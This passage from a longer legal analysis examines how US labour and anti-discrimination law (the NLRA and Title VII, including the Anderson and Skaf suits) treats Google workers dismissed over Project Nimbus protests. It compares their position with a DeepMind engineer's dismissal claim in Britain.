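The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together over their pay and working conditions, whether or not they belong to a union. Workers who think an employer has punished them for this can file a charge with the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), a federal agency. If its officials find merit in the charge, they issue a formal complaint and argue the case before a judge.

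The dismissed workers filed a charge on 29 April 2024. They described the protest as peaceful, non-disruptive and "directly and explicitly connected to their terms and conditions of work". They also said Google had punished some people for "perceived participation", which would cover those who only watched.

Protest against Google's sales to Israel is hard to defend as a workplace matter because the sales do not change an engineer's wages, hours or safety. John Logan, a professor of labour at San Francisco State University, told Alba and Love that technology workers could argue that having a say in how their employer uses their work is a key workplace issue. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court took a fairly broad view of what employees may campaign about, and protected a union newsletter that discussed the minimum wage and state labour law. But it added that some causes are too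 remote from employees' interests as employees to be protected.

A 1953 Supreme Court case, *NLRB v. Local Union No. 1229*, is less helpful to the protesters. The court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who, during a contract dispute, had distributed handbills that attacked the quality of their station's programmes but did not mention the dispute. A protest that only attacked Nimbus would face the same objection. The 2024 protesters also demanded that Google deal with the harassment of Palestinian, Arab and Muslim staff, which is plainly a working condition. But in *NLRB v. Fansteel* (1939), the court held that an employer could dismiss strikers who seized its buildings, so protesters who refused to leave may have lost protection that the others kept.

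An earlier group of Google activists, dismissed in late 2019, got further with the NLRB, which issued a complaint in 2020. According to Brightmine's *NLRB Files Complaint Against Google for Illegally Spying On, Firing Employees*, they had protested against Google's work for US Customs and Border Protection, its treatment of contractors and its hiring of an anti-union consultancy. Because the protests covered all three issues, the complaint does not establish that protest about a customer alone is protected. Google said it had dismissed them for breaking data security rules. One of them, Laurence Berland, settled with Google in 2021. Fortune (2021) notes that the board can order an employer to reinstate a worker with back pay but cannot impose punitive damages.

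By contrast, a marketing manager who quit Google failed to persuade federal labour regulators that the company had retaliated against her for opposing Nimbus, according to KQED's *Protesting 'Project Nimbus'*.

The 2024 charge had produced no reported decision after two years. The NLRB's public docket, *Google, LLC* (2024), still listed it as open in mid-May 2026. The only document on the docket was the workers' charge, although the board warns that its list of documents is incomplete.

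### Title VII and the two lawsuits

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination at work because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and retaliation against an employee for opposing it. Pospis Law (2026) explains that the employee must show that their opposition was protected, that the employer knew about it, and that they were treated harmfully because of it. Retaliation need not be the employer's only motive, but since *University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center v. Nassar* (2013) the employee must show that the employer would not have acted without that motive.

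A cloud contract with a foreign government is not an employment practice, however the customer uses it. An employee who complains that managers ignore abuse of Arab colleagues is therefore opposing something Title VII forbids, but an employee who only says "Drop Nimbus" is not. The sit-ins combined both messages, so the former employees will have to show that Google acted because of the discrimination complaint.

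In *Anderson v. Google LLC*, a proposed class action filed in California on 17 April 2025, dismissed workers argue that Title VII protected their protests. Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the protests were too unreasonable and disruptive to be protected, according to a 2025 scheduling order from the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

On 18 September 2025, Judge Beth Labson Freeman refused to dismiss the Title VII claim. Courts balance an employee's right to oppose discrimination with the employer's interest in running its business, and she held that this balancing required evidence about what each side had done. She pointed out that the court in every case Google cited had ruled at a later stage.

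Most of the state law claims survived for the same reason. Bloomberg's *Google Must Defend Pro-Palestinian Workers’ Retaliation Claim* (2025) is too broad in reporting that the judge dismissed the state law claims. According to HR Dive, she dismissed a claim under San Francisco's police code because California's discrimination statute already covers the same subject. She also dismissed the New York claims because none of the plaintiffs lived in New York or worked for Google there, but she let them add plaintiffs who did.

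The workers have not won their case. On a motion to dismiss, the judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether they amount to a plausible claim. Google can then dispute the facts and ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial when the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide. An employee of the chipmaker Microchip lost a retaliation claim that way in October 2025. He said the company had dismissed him over posts about Israel and Palestine, but he had no evidence that he had engaged in activity protected by California's discrimination statute, according to Bloomberg's *Microchip Trims Suit on Firing Over Israel-Palestine Statements* (2025).

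The July 2026 ruling came in a separate case, *Skaf v. Google LLC*, in New York. Joelle Skaf, an Arab American engineer who had worked at Google since 2009, helped plan the sit-ins and joined the one in New York. Her suit has 24 counts, including claims of unequal pay and breaches of whistleblower protections, according to Ynetnews' *Ex-Google staffer sues tech giant for alleged anti-Palestinian bias*. On 29 July Judge Jesse Furman dismissed part of the suit and let the rest proceed, as the law professor Eugene Volokh reported in Reason. Google says it fired her for disrupting the workplace and making colleagues feel threatened.

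Skaf's account shows that Title VII can protect one part of a person's protest and not another. In early March 2024 she asked on an internal forum whether Google should cancel Nimbus to avoid complicity in war crimes, which was opposition to a contract. About a week later she complained to Google's employee relations department about racial and ethnic harassment, and that is the kind of opposition Title VII protects. She says that immediately after this complaint Google abandoned talks about moving her to a job with better prospects.

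### The London facts under American law

The DeepMind engineer's flyers, emails and forum posts were much milder than the 2024 protests. No published account describes him blocking anyone's way, entering an executive's office or refusing to leave. Google would therefore find it hard to use its main justification for the 2024 dismissals against him.

What he wrote would still cause him trouble under American law. None of his reported messages complained about discrimination against staff, so Title VII's retaliation rule would probably not apply. His flyer about "military AI" attacked what the company sells, as the television technicians' handbills did. The other line, "Is your paycheck worth this?", mentions pay but does not ask for more. His emails encouraging colleagues to join a union would have the best chance of protection, since protecting organising is a central purpose of the National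 Labor Relations Act. In Britain, by contrast, the flyers are central to his case.

A dispute at Meta looks closer to the DeepMind engineer's on the facts. HR Dive reports that a Muslim employee sued the company in June 2025, saying it had reprimanded him and threatened further discipline over forum posts expressing solidarity with Palestinians in Gaza. The two sides then agreed to arbitration, which is normally private, so the case may never produce a public ruling.

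Most American employees also have no general right to a fair dismissal. In nearly every state, employment is "at will", so an employer can dismiss someone for any reason the law does not forbid. The New York engineer who says he only watched cannot win just by proving that Google made a mistake or never asked for his side. In Britain, an employee with two years' service could challenge the dismissal on those grounds, and a company that dismissed him by email without a hearing would probably lose. If the DeepMind engineer had less than two years' service, his position would be closer to that of an American employee.

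US and British law also differ in which beliefs they protect at work. Title VII protects religion, and the federal agency that enforces it extends this to moral beliefs held as strongly as traditional religious ones, but not to political or social philosophies. The engineer's conviction about war crimes might qualify, though less easily than under the Equality Act. In *Friedman v. Southern California Permanente Medical Group* (2002), a California appeal court held that a vegan's beliefs were not a religious creed under state law, whereas Casamitjana's ethical veganism qualified for protection in Britain.

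California protects employees' political activity. Catherine Fisk, a law professor at Berkeley, told KQED that saying American companies should not contract with the Israeli government was "almost certainly protected". But she thought Google might be able to argue that the protection did not cover employees who accused the company itself of immoral conduct while working for it. The DeepMind engineer's flyers made such an accusation.

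### What the American cases suggest about Google

Skaf's lawsuit describes a moderation rule that could matter to the London tribunal claim. On 12 October 2023, days after the Hamas attack, Google's internal moderators advised staff to avoid discussing events in Israel and Palestine. Skaf later reported a message saying "Israel will prevail", but the moderators left it up, apparently because it predated the advice. When she posted "Palestine will prevail", they removed her post as disruptive and temporarily banned her from the platform.

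These are allegations, and the date, if true, is a neutral explanation. But advice to avoid a subject restricts what employees say rather than how they say it. If that advice applied at DeepMind in 2025, it might explain why HR discouraged the engineer from linking Google UK to the war in Gaza. His lawyers could ask Google for the advice, any British version of it, and records of how moderators enforced it.

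Other parts of Skaf's history support Google's claim that it tolerates criticism and punishes disruption. By her own account, she had questioned Nimbus since 2021 and signed a petition against it. Google "informally flagged" her at first but did not reprimand her, and it dismissed her only after the sit-in. But she also says her last performance review faulted her for "divisive language", which is a complaint about what she said.

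Google's handling of the 2024 protests also differs from the engineer's account of his own case. In the United States, Google dismissed 28 people in little more than a day, and at least one of them says he was dismissed without hearing from HR. In London, the engineer says, HR held several meetings with him before his job ended. The two cases probably involved different managers, and they fell under different employment law.

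An employment tribunal will have to decide why those managers acted as they did, and an American verdict would not settle that question. A jury in *Anderson* might find for Google solely because protesters occupied an office, which the engineer is not accused of doing, or for the workers because they had opposed discrimination against colleagues, which his reported messages were not about.
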